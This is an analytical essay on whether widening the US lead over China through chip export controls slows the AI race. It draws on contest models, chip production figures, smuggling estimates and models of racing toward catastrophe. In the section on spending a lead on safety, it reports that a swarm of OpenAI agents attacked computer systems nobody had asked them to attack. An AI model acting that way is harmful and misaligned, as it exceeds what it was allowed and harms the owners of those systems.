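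Widening the lead saves spending only if somebody imposes the advantage and the racers cannot compete for it. An export control that takes effect without warning comes close to this, but if a government announces or hints at the control months ahead, the target has time to stockpile chips. In the lottery contest, if the target expects the control to double its costs, its expected gain from the race falls from 25 to 11, so it would pay up to 14 to prevent that. The control would have cut total spending by less than 6, so stockpiling can cost more than the control would save. If stockpiling works, the racers are level again and total effort returns to 50.

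In the all-pay auction, the target would pay nothing to stay level, because equal racers expect no gain, but it would spend money to get ahead. The leader has a stronger motive in both models: doubling its rival's costs is worth 19 to it in the lottery contest and 50 in the all-pay auction. Companies on the leading side therefore have good reason to lobby for controls. Lobbying wastes money but doesn't speed up research, so someone worried only about fast progress should mind it less than a rush to build data centres.

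### Leads that grow or shrink

In these examples, a racer keeps whatever lead it wins. In practice, laggards copy the leader's methods and hire its staff, which shrinks the lead and raises effort again. A lead that grows by itself would lower effort further. But racers who expect leads to grow will fight harder for an early one, so this growth lowers total effort only if it is already settled who leads.

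The argument that AI leads will compound is that AI systems now do part of the research, so the developer with the best model should speed up most. METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some support to the premise that AI contributes to the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models.

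Acceleration at one company doesn't show that it is pulling away from its rivals. OpenAI seems to have sped up as well. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got two years of delayed gains at once. If that is right, OpenAI's acceleration looks more like catching up than like a compounding lead.

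Automated research also lowers the cost of progress, which raises total effort. Suppose it halves the leader's unit cost and cuts the laggard's by a quarter. The gap widens, making the leader one and a half times as efficient as the laggard, but total effort still rises from 50 to 80 in the lottery contest and from 100 to 111 in the all-pay auction.

A lead that compounds does not necessarily get longer in time. Suppose each laboratory's speed depends only on how good its own models are. A laggard that is three months behind then reaches every level of capability three months after the leader, even if progress accelerates. The difference in capability grows, and at some point three months may be enough to settle the race. The delay itself grows only if the laggard is slower than the leader was at the same level, for instance because it has fewer chips to run its automated researchers.

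## Compute denial as a handicap: what chip controls have done

In the contest models, American export controls on chips act as a handicap. Chinese developers can still make progress, but each unit of progress takes them more resources.

Figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that sells neither chips nor models, give a rough estimate of this handicap. Nvidia's B300 chip costs about $40,000 and can do 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations per second. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will probably charge about $20,000 for its Ascend 950DT, which can do 2 quadrillion. At those prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia's chip buys about 3.4 times as much arithmetic. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a finished model can generate text for users, and the two chips may offer about the same bandwidth per dollar, so the handicap falls mainly on training.

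Laboratories pay for staff, data and electricity as well as chips. If chips are half of a laboratory's costs and nothing else can replace them, making them 3.4 times as expensive multiplies the laboratory's unit cost by 2.2. With stakes of 100, total effort then falls from 50 to 31 in the lottery contest and from 100 to 33 in the all-pay auction. If chips were the whole cost, total effort would fall to 23 and 19 respectively.

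A control can also limit how many chips the laggard can get at any price. Suppose that in the lottery contest the laggard can get only enough chips for 10 units of effort, when it would otherwise choose 25. The leader then does best with about 22 units, so total effort is about 32. Multiplying the laggard's unit cost by 2.2 would produce the same effort levels, but the laggard would spend about 22 instead of 10. Under the limit, the laggard would pay up to 2.2 for one more unit, more than twice the normal price. The limit therefore leaves it with spare money and a strong motive to spend that money on getting around the control.

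### Four years of rules

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. It added to these controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and again in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended chip licensing worldwide and controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop this rule, and never enforced it.

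In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the controls on selling China chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200. Officials had presumed they would refuse a license for these sales, but now they judge each application separately. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American customer's order, and it can ship to China at most half as much of the chip as it ships to customers in the United States. This limits the laggard to a fraction of the leader's supply, which is a much milder handicap than a ban.

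The bureau then began to close gaps. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that a firm with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the firm is located, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Chinese firms may have spent the previous 18 months buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips through foreign subsidiaries without licences, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had ever existed.

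The newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers chips that never enter China. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, while training a leading model takes tens of thousands.

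The rule exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

Reports give different dates for the rule because it came out in steps. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November. The bureau filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from publication, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

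### From chips to models

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output would equal 23 million H100s and Huawei's would equal 880,000, less than 4 percent as much. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, Huawei's output would reach only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, on assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. The article argues for keeping the controls, but its figure for 2026 agrees with Epoch's. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) repeats the figures for 2026 and 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and wants tighter controls.

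These percentages compare the output of two companies, not the computing power available to each country's developers. Nvidia sells worldwide, American developers also use chips designed by Google and Amazon, and Chinese developers obtain Nvidia's chips in several ways. Anthropic cites a study estimating that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. That is less than half the 25-fold difference between Nvidia and Huawei.

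The gap between the models themselves is much narrower. Epoch AI finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. It also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, gives the same figure for Chinese open-weight models. In the latest report, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind.

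Other estimates compare performance scores. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence, which sells research to investors, put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 percent in October, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap. None of these percentages converts neatly into months, because half a year of progress may raise the score by only a point or two on a test that the best models have nearly mastered.

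Results also depend on who chooses the tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 with scores on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in an index, behind both models.

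A huge gap in chips produces only a modest gap in models, partly because each step in performance tends to require several times as much computing power as the one before. A developer with a tenth of the compute is therefore only a step or two behind. If leading developers quadrupled their compute every year, a rival with an eleventh as much would be about 21 months behind, and one with a twenty-fifth would be about 28 months behind. This calculation is crude, but most estimates of the actual gap are much smaller, between four and nine months. Chinese laboratories must either have more compute for training than expected from the chip figures or be making up for the shortage in other ways.

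The contest argument depends on the controls having widened the gap between models, and they have not clearly done so. Huawei's output is falling further behind Nvidia's, but the gap between models has fluctuated and was probably narrower in mid-2026 than its average since 2023. Anthropic argues that China would have matched or overtaken the United States without the controls. That may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

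### Smuggling, renting and copying

Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent, but says they have kept up mainly by evading the controls and copying American models. Evidence of large-scale evasion is now strong. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the data behind the estimate.

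Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China records where imported goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in China's figures for trade with Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade, by value, as Taiwan does. Some of these are ordinary servers, which the controls do not cover. But servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian trade average between $350,000 and $450,000 each, which suggests AI servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. If a $400,000 server holds eight chips as fast as the average Nvidia chip made in 2026, $11 billion buys nearly as much computing power as Huawei will produce that year.

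Prosecutors have brought some large cases. Anthropic notes that they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

Smuggling limits the size of the handicap. A Chinese laboratory does not have to pay 3.4 times as much for its computing if it can buy smuggled Nvidia chips at, say, 50 percent above the usual price. If smugglers could meet all the demand at that price, and chips were the only cost, total effort in the lottery contest would be 40, compared with 23 if the laboratory had to rely on Huawei.

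Companies can avoid smugglers' mark-ups by renting chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic cited in May 2026. At that time, the controls covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January to extend them to remote use, but the Senate had not passed the bill.

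The November rule directly targets this practice, and suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have paused related loans. They also note that a Chinese company may still legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

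Distillation is another way around the compute shortage. A developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's stronger model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating all the research behind them. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all condemned the practice, and all three have a commercial interest in stopping it.

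In the contest models, distillation raises total effort by shrinking the leader's head start. Copying the leader helps a laggard get close but is much less useful for overtaking, so distillation tends to keep a race close. Distillation also requires computing power, and Anthropic expects that tighter chip limits would hamper it.

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stop both evasion of chip controls and distillation. Its main aim is to keep democracies ahead of the Chinese government, but it also argues that a close race would push American and Chinese companies to release models faster and with less testing.

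### A cheaper source at home

Chinese chipmakers could lawfully shrink the handicap by making better chips, but Epoch AI expects this to help little before 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Chinese producers can supply to Huawei, and Epoch expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 percent.

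Processors are a problem for China too. American controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of the country, and Epoch thinks Chinese versions are unlikely before 2030. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier, TSMC, and Epoch expects that ratio to persist.

Other analyses are more optimistic about Chinese production. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, puts Chinese high-bandwidth memory one generation behind the best, whereas Epoch puts it two behind. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecasts that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of its capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year, but without enough memory to go with them, most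 would never become usable chips.

Huawei can fall further behind Nvidia every year and still make it cheaper for Chinese laboratories to race. Total effort can then rise, because in the lottery contest it rises as the sum of the racers' unit costs falls. Suppose that better Chinese chips cut the laggard's unit cost from 3.4 to 2, while better Nvidia chips cut the leader's from 1 to 0.4. The leader's advantage grows from 3.4-fold to fivefold, but total effort also rises, from 23 to 42.

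### Did China race harder?

People who think the controls reduced Chinese effort can point to the laboratories' own complaints. Anthropic reports that leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of computing power is a chief constraint on their models and blame export controls for it. An executive at one Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying restricted American chips would be "huge, really huge". Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, is relaying these remarks second-hand, and Chinese executives may have their own reasons to complain, such as winning state support. But chip prices support the complaints. By Epoch's figures, $12 billion of Huawei's chips provides about as much raw computing power as $3.5 billion of Nvidia's.

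On this view, China would have built up its own chip industry even without the controls, which deprived it of the best machines for doing so. Anthropic points out that the government launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years before the controls began. The cloud executive also dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If the executive is right, withholding those chips does little to speed it up.

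The opposite view is that the controls created a demand for Chinese chips among Chinese companies that state funding for chip factories could not. Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026). The forecast is based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Eighteen months earlier, Nvidia supplied most of the AI chips that Chinese cloud companies used, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang now puts its share of the Chinese market at zero. Morgan Stanley expects that market to reach $67 billion by 2030, which gives Huawei and its suppliers a reason to invest.

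The lottery contest shows why a control could have this effect. While Nvidia's chips are freely available and the laggard's unit cost is 1, a Chinese chip that would give it a unit cost of 2 is worth nothing to it. Once a control raises the laggard's unit cost to 3.4, the same Chinese chip adds about 6 to its expected gain, and a chip as good as Nvidia's adds about 20. A control therefore creates demand for second-rate chips, and the revenue from selling them helps pay for better ones.

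Chinese laboratories do not look discouraged by the chip controls. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in their fourth year, is by far the largest open-weight model and almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4.

Both views can be right if one is about effort and the other about spending. Suppose the laggard's unit cost rises from 1 to 3.4 while the prize doubles in value for both sides. In the lottery contest, the laggard's spending rises from 25 to 35, but its effort falls from 25 units to 10. The most likely account of China since 2022 seems similar, with its companies and government spending more and getting less progress for each yuan than they would have with free access to Nvidia's chips. Orders for Huawei's chips don't show how far the extra spending offsets the higher cost, especially as many of them replace orders that would have gone to Nvidia.

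The complaints about shortages are also evidence against part of the contest argument. A laboratory that wants more chips than it can get, or pays smugglers for them, is trying to race harder and has not concluded that the race is hopeless. If the controls have held back Chinese effort, it is probably by making chips scarcer and progress more expensive, rather than by persuading Chinese developers that they cannot catch up.

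Comparing China before and after the controls cannot isolate their effect, because too much else changed. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, less than eight weeks after the first controls, gave developers everywhere, including in the United States, reason to think the prize was larger. A rise in Chinese investment after 2022 could therefore be a response to the controls, to ChatGPT or to both. It is also impossible to observe how much China would have invested over the same years with free access to chips.

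Better evidence would come from comparing research spending at firms that lost access to American technology with spending at similar firms that kept it. But the firms that kept access might also be expanding, to supply the affected firms or to take their customers, and the comparison would then misstate the effect on China as a whole. More research spending would also not necessarily mean more progress.

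The November rule may offer a better test of whether denial reduces effort. Companies that trained their models in rented data centres abroad stand to lose that computing power by February 2027 unless the data centres get licences, while companies that already relied on chips inside China stand to lose much less. If the companies that rented abroad cut their plans for new models, that would suggest denial does reduce effort. If they spent heavily on Huawei's chips and trained just as much, that would suggest the reverse. However, only a handful of companies are large enough to compare, and they have had warning since at least January, when the House passed its bill.

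Nobody appears to have measured how total racing effort varies with the size of the gap, either between China and the United States or between any other AI developers. A researcher would have to measure both sides' progress in the same units, which Epoch's index of capabilities makes possible, and then check whether their combined progress was slower when the gap was 14 months than when it was four. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because the gap itself depends on how hard each side has been trying.

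## Whether the leader slows down

Chip controls appear to have made progress more expensive for Chinese laboratories without convincing them that the race is lost. In both of the two-racer models, the discouragement effect also works on the leader, which can relax once no rival is close. But the leading American laboratories have close rivals in their own country, and holding China back does not widen their lead over those rivals.

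### Rivals at home

Suppose three racers each have a stake of 100 and a unit cost of 1, and a government then raises the third racer's costs. In the all-pay auction, total effort averages 100 both before and after the change, however far the third racer falls behind. The two leaders still have equal reaches, so their combined effort still uses up, on average, the full value of the prize.

In the lottery contest, three equal racers exert a total of 66.7 units of effort. The total falls as the third racer's costs rise, and reaches 50 when those costs have doubled. At that point the third racer drops out and leaves two equal racers, so raising its costs further changes nothing.

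Neither leader slows down along the way. Each exerts 22.2 units of effort against two equal rivals and 25 units once one of them has gone. With less total effort in the contest, each extra unit improves a leader's odds more, and the remaining rival is still strong enough to be worth competing against. The reduction in total effort therefore comes entirely from the third racer.

The reduction is even smaller when several laboratories share the lead. If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and one Chinese laboratory were equals, total effort in the lottery contest would be 75. Raising the Chinese laboratory's costs by half would push it out of the contest, but total effort would fall only to 66.7, and each American laboratory would work harder than before.

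Taken literally, the lottery model implies that Chinese laboratories should have quit already, since the chip handicap, by a rough estimate, more than doubles their costs. They are still racing, perhaps because they also compete for prizes that American companies can hardly win, such as contracts with the Chinese government. If so, controls have more room to slow Chinese laboratories, but American ones have less reason to respond when their Chinese rivals slow down.

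The two-racer models would fit better if one American company were far ahead of all the others, or if the government merged the laboratories into a single project.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan estimates how much competition speeds up laboratories. He models three equal laboratories during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends a fixed 5 percent of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

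A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. Racing laboratories are compared with laboratories under a common rule that sets the same research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
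|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Racing adds 69 percentage points of risk compared with the common rule. Part of this increase comes from the contest for the prize, and the rest comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, because its rivals bear the other two thirds. If Gan removes the contest first, 91 percent of the extra risk disappears. If Gan first makes each laboratory count all the danger it creates, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the extra risk, so its average share across the two orders is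 65 percent.

The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger will run large risks even for a modest prize. When Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race from 75 to 25 percent, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the extra risk if it is removed first and 44 percent on average.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the importance of arriving early at a level that makes racing laboratories spend 50 percent of their compute on research. The contest had to account for most of their speed because the model's other motives are too weak.

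In the table, two laboratories race much less than three, mostly because of an assumption that each laboratory creates a smaller part of the danger when there are more of them. The table therefore supports removing a rival less strongly than it seems to. Gan also gives a formula for laboratories whose danger does not depend on how many others there are. It gives the smallest safety benefit for which a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay, measured as a reduction in cumulative hazard (a running total of danger, in which 0.12 means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe). This benefit is 0.075 for two laboratories, 0.083 for three and 0.080 for four, compared with only 0.050 for two under the assumption. Without the assumption, going from three laboratories to two therefore increases the remaining laboratories' willingness to wait by much less, and going from four to three slightly reduces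 it, much as in the lottery contest.

Gan assumes the three laboratories are level, but the same formula for winning the prize can be used to estimate the effect of a lead. If one laboratory falls two years behind, the other two each gain only about 6 percent less from arriving a month sooner, because they are still level with each other. A laboratory two years ahead of both rivals would gain about half as much as it would if all three were level, so it would have considerably less reason to race. A lead over China alone would therefore barely reduce the incentive for American laboratories to race each other.

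One cautious laboratory can only partly slow the race by itself. In Gan's model, which has three laboratories, when one cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

### A leader that profits from progress

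So far the prize has had a fixed value, which means a leader that is sure of winning gains nothing from further progress. But a real laboratory with no rivals would still earn more from a better model. If customers would pay more than the cost of the first 20 units of progress, the leader would make those units even without a rival. In the earlier lottery example, doubling the laggard's costs reduced the leader's effort from 25 units to 22. If the leader would make 20 units anyway, even a far larger handicap could reduce its effort by only another two.

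Anthropic seems to expect a lot from further progress. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company as winning the AI race and preparing to go public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A company that expects such a market has plenty of reason to keep improving its product after its rivals have dropped out.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this situation in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a second paper on racing and disaster. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Development costs nothing. A firm's profit rises at a proportional rate α with each unit of its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with each unit of its rival's, so both firms gain if they advance together.

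A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and rises at a constant speed g, slower than the firms can race. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, and only then, a disaster can strike and end both firms' profits.

Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning, in which the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race at first but then pauses until either the threshold or the follower reaches it. Once both firms are level at the threshold, they advance at the threshold's speed, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

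The follower never becomes discouraged, because it saves nothing by giving up. Another unit of capability raises the follower's profit by the same percentage however far behind it is. Catching up also adds no danger, since the risk depends only on the leader.

A lead lets the leader slow down without immediately losing its place. If the leader moves at the threshold's speed, g, while the follower races at speed 1, the follower needs gap ÷ (1 − g) units of time to catch up. For example, if g is one half, the follower closes a gap of 0.1 in 0.2 units of time. The leader uses that time to avoid a disaster that would end its profits. It would have no reason to slow down if the only danger were losing the race.

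Whether it wants to slow depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing from the threshold would be:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race, and permanent pacing is not an equilibrium;
- from there up to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
- above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In the middle range, the leader slows only if it trusts the follower to stop racing once they are level. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts at the threshold with a gap of 0.1, and its payoffs are multiples of its initial rate of profit. It gets 0.345 if it races forever. If it slows and the follower keeps racing after drawing level, it gets 0.340. If it slows and both firms pace once they are level, it gets 0.370 by the same formulas.

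A wider lead makes this leader less willing to slow. If the risk is the same at any distance above the threshold, slowing with a gap of 0.3 instead of 0.1 is worth 0.344, just less than racing. The leader's advantage would shrink for three times as long before its rival slowed too. Fudenberg and Koh make a related point about the follower, which has a reason to race because the leader would be less inclined to wait for it if it held back. Whatever the gap, the leader slows above the middle range and races below it, so the only effect of widening the gap is to make some leaders race that would have slowed.

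If chip controls permanently held the follower below the threshold's speed, the leader would slow only when the hazard was above (1 − g)α. It would no longer lose its lead by slowing, but it also could not persuade the follower to slow in return.

This result depends heavily on how the leader's profit changes as it advances. In the model, a step forward raises that profit by the same percentage whether the rival is close or far behind. If customers mainly pay for whichever AI model is best, and don't care by how much, a leader with a wide gap would gain little from extending it, as the contest argument assumes. AI companies probably face a mix of both, since they compete for the same customers but also sell improved models for work that no earlier model could do.

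### Spending a lead on safety

Many advocates of a wide lead value it more for giving the leader time to spend on safety than for discouraging the laggard. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up part of it, if necessary, to make powerful AI safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar case to ChinaTalk in February 2025. Asked how warnings about racing fitted with support for export controls, he said the two "aren't really opposed", and that he worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched.

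Anthropic developed the argument in May 2026, when it proposed securing a lead of 12 to 24 months. It argued that a close race puts pressure on companies and may also make governments hesitate to regulate AI for fear of falling behind. It also argued that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

Four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the leaders to use some of that time. He wrote that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models, because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He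 thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises the essay's passage on China. By its account, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) later summarised the plan for China as seeking cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls are meant to keep China behind while America slows, and this reasoning does not depend on Chinese laboratories becoming discouraged.

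The argument that a wider lead lets the leader slow down is better than the argument that it discourages the laggard, because it holds even if the laggard races at full speed. But how long the leader can go slowly depends on whether its lead comes from a head start or from a lasting handicap on the laggard. If a leader 12 months ahead halves its speed while the laggard continues at the leader's old speed, the laggard draws level after 24 months. The race is then close again, and both sides have more dangerous systems than before. If chip controls also limit the laggard to half speed, the leader can stay at half speed and keep its lead for as long as the controls hold.

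The American lead, perhaps seven to nine months, is shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants. Others think even two years would be far too little. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and therefore probably an international agreement. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. If that failed, Lifland thinks the United States should develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, and find ways to slow China down. Compute denial would fit into that fallback.

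In Gan's model, a shared rule that can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, about the shortest lead Anthropic hopes for, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. With no limit on the delay, the laboratories would take an extra 51 months and the chance would fall to 6 percent. Even a one-year delay reduces the risk a lot in this scenario, but most of the possible reduction requires a much longer one.

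A lead over China also doesn't protect an American laboratory from its American rivals. If Anthropic alone spent six months on safety, OpenAI or Google could overtake it, however far behind the Chinese were. Somebody has to make all the leading laboratories slow down together. A lead makes it easier for a government to justify a rule requiring this, because the objection that China would win carries less weight. But the slowdown comes from the rule, which a government with a lead can still decline to impose.

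### Wanting the lead in order to go faster

Trying to get a lead is a form of racing, and most people who want one ask for more than restrictions on a rival's chips. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage* (2025), an opinion article, called for "proactive development efforts" alongside strong export controls. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* reported that Anthropic wanted tighter controls on chips and "decisive action to maintain technological leadership".

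In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic likewise calls for democracies to adopt AI faster, and hopes people will look back on 2026 as the year American AI broke away from its competitors. Wider adoption doesn't necessarily speed up research at first, and serving customers uses chips that could otherwise train models. But it also brings in revenue that pays for more chips.

The lottery contest shows how this can undo the benefit. If doubling the laggard's unit cost lowers total effort from 50 units to 33, also halving the leader's cost raises it back to 40. The leader's own effort rises from 22 units to 32, compared with 25 when the racers were level. A government that did both would put its rival further behind and reduce total effort, but its own laboratories would be going faster than before either policy.

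Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage. If that is right, a leader is never secure enough to relax. It has to keep renewing its lead, and every month it spends on safety uses up some of that lead.

Amodei acknowledges part of this problem in the November essay, where he says that a leading company can pull others more strongly towards better safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Those decisions suggest that some leaders will give up some of their lead for safety, but this depends on who the leader is.

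### What American developers have done

American companies have led since 2023 and are still expanding quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Google and Amazon were making more of their own chips to meet demand from American laboratories, and that those laboratories had a "colossal" capital advantage over Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in a single private funding round in September 2026.

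American laboratories' heavy spending despite a moderate lead over China is weak evidence about whether they would cut back if they had a lead of two years. They may be spending so much because a lead of several months is too short to feel safe, because they fear one another, or because they expect customers to pay for better models.

Many people inside the companies want to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in favour of pacing the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support after Amodei's September essay.

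Karpf agrees that racing for market share and investors' money is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company is in front. A rule that slowed everyone equally would benefit the leader by keeping it ahead. That motive cannot explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also welcomed the idea. Gan's model would predict their support, since all the laboratories gain from a common rule even though each would gain more by breaking it.

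The government has responded by letting the companies set their own speed. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for each company to set up internal safety controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Basu summarises it as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". President Trump called the accord morally binding, and Amodei called it only "a start".

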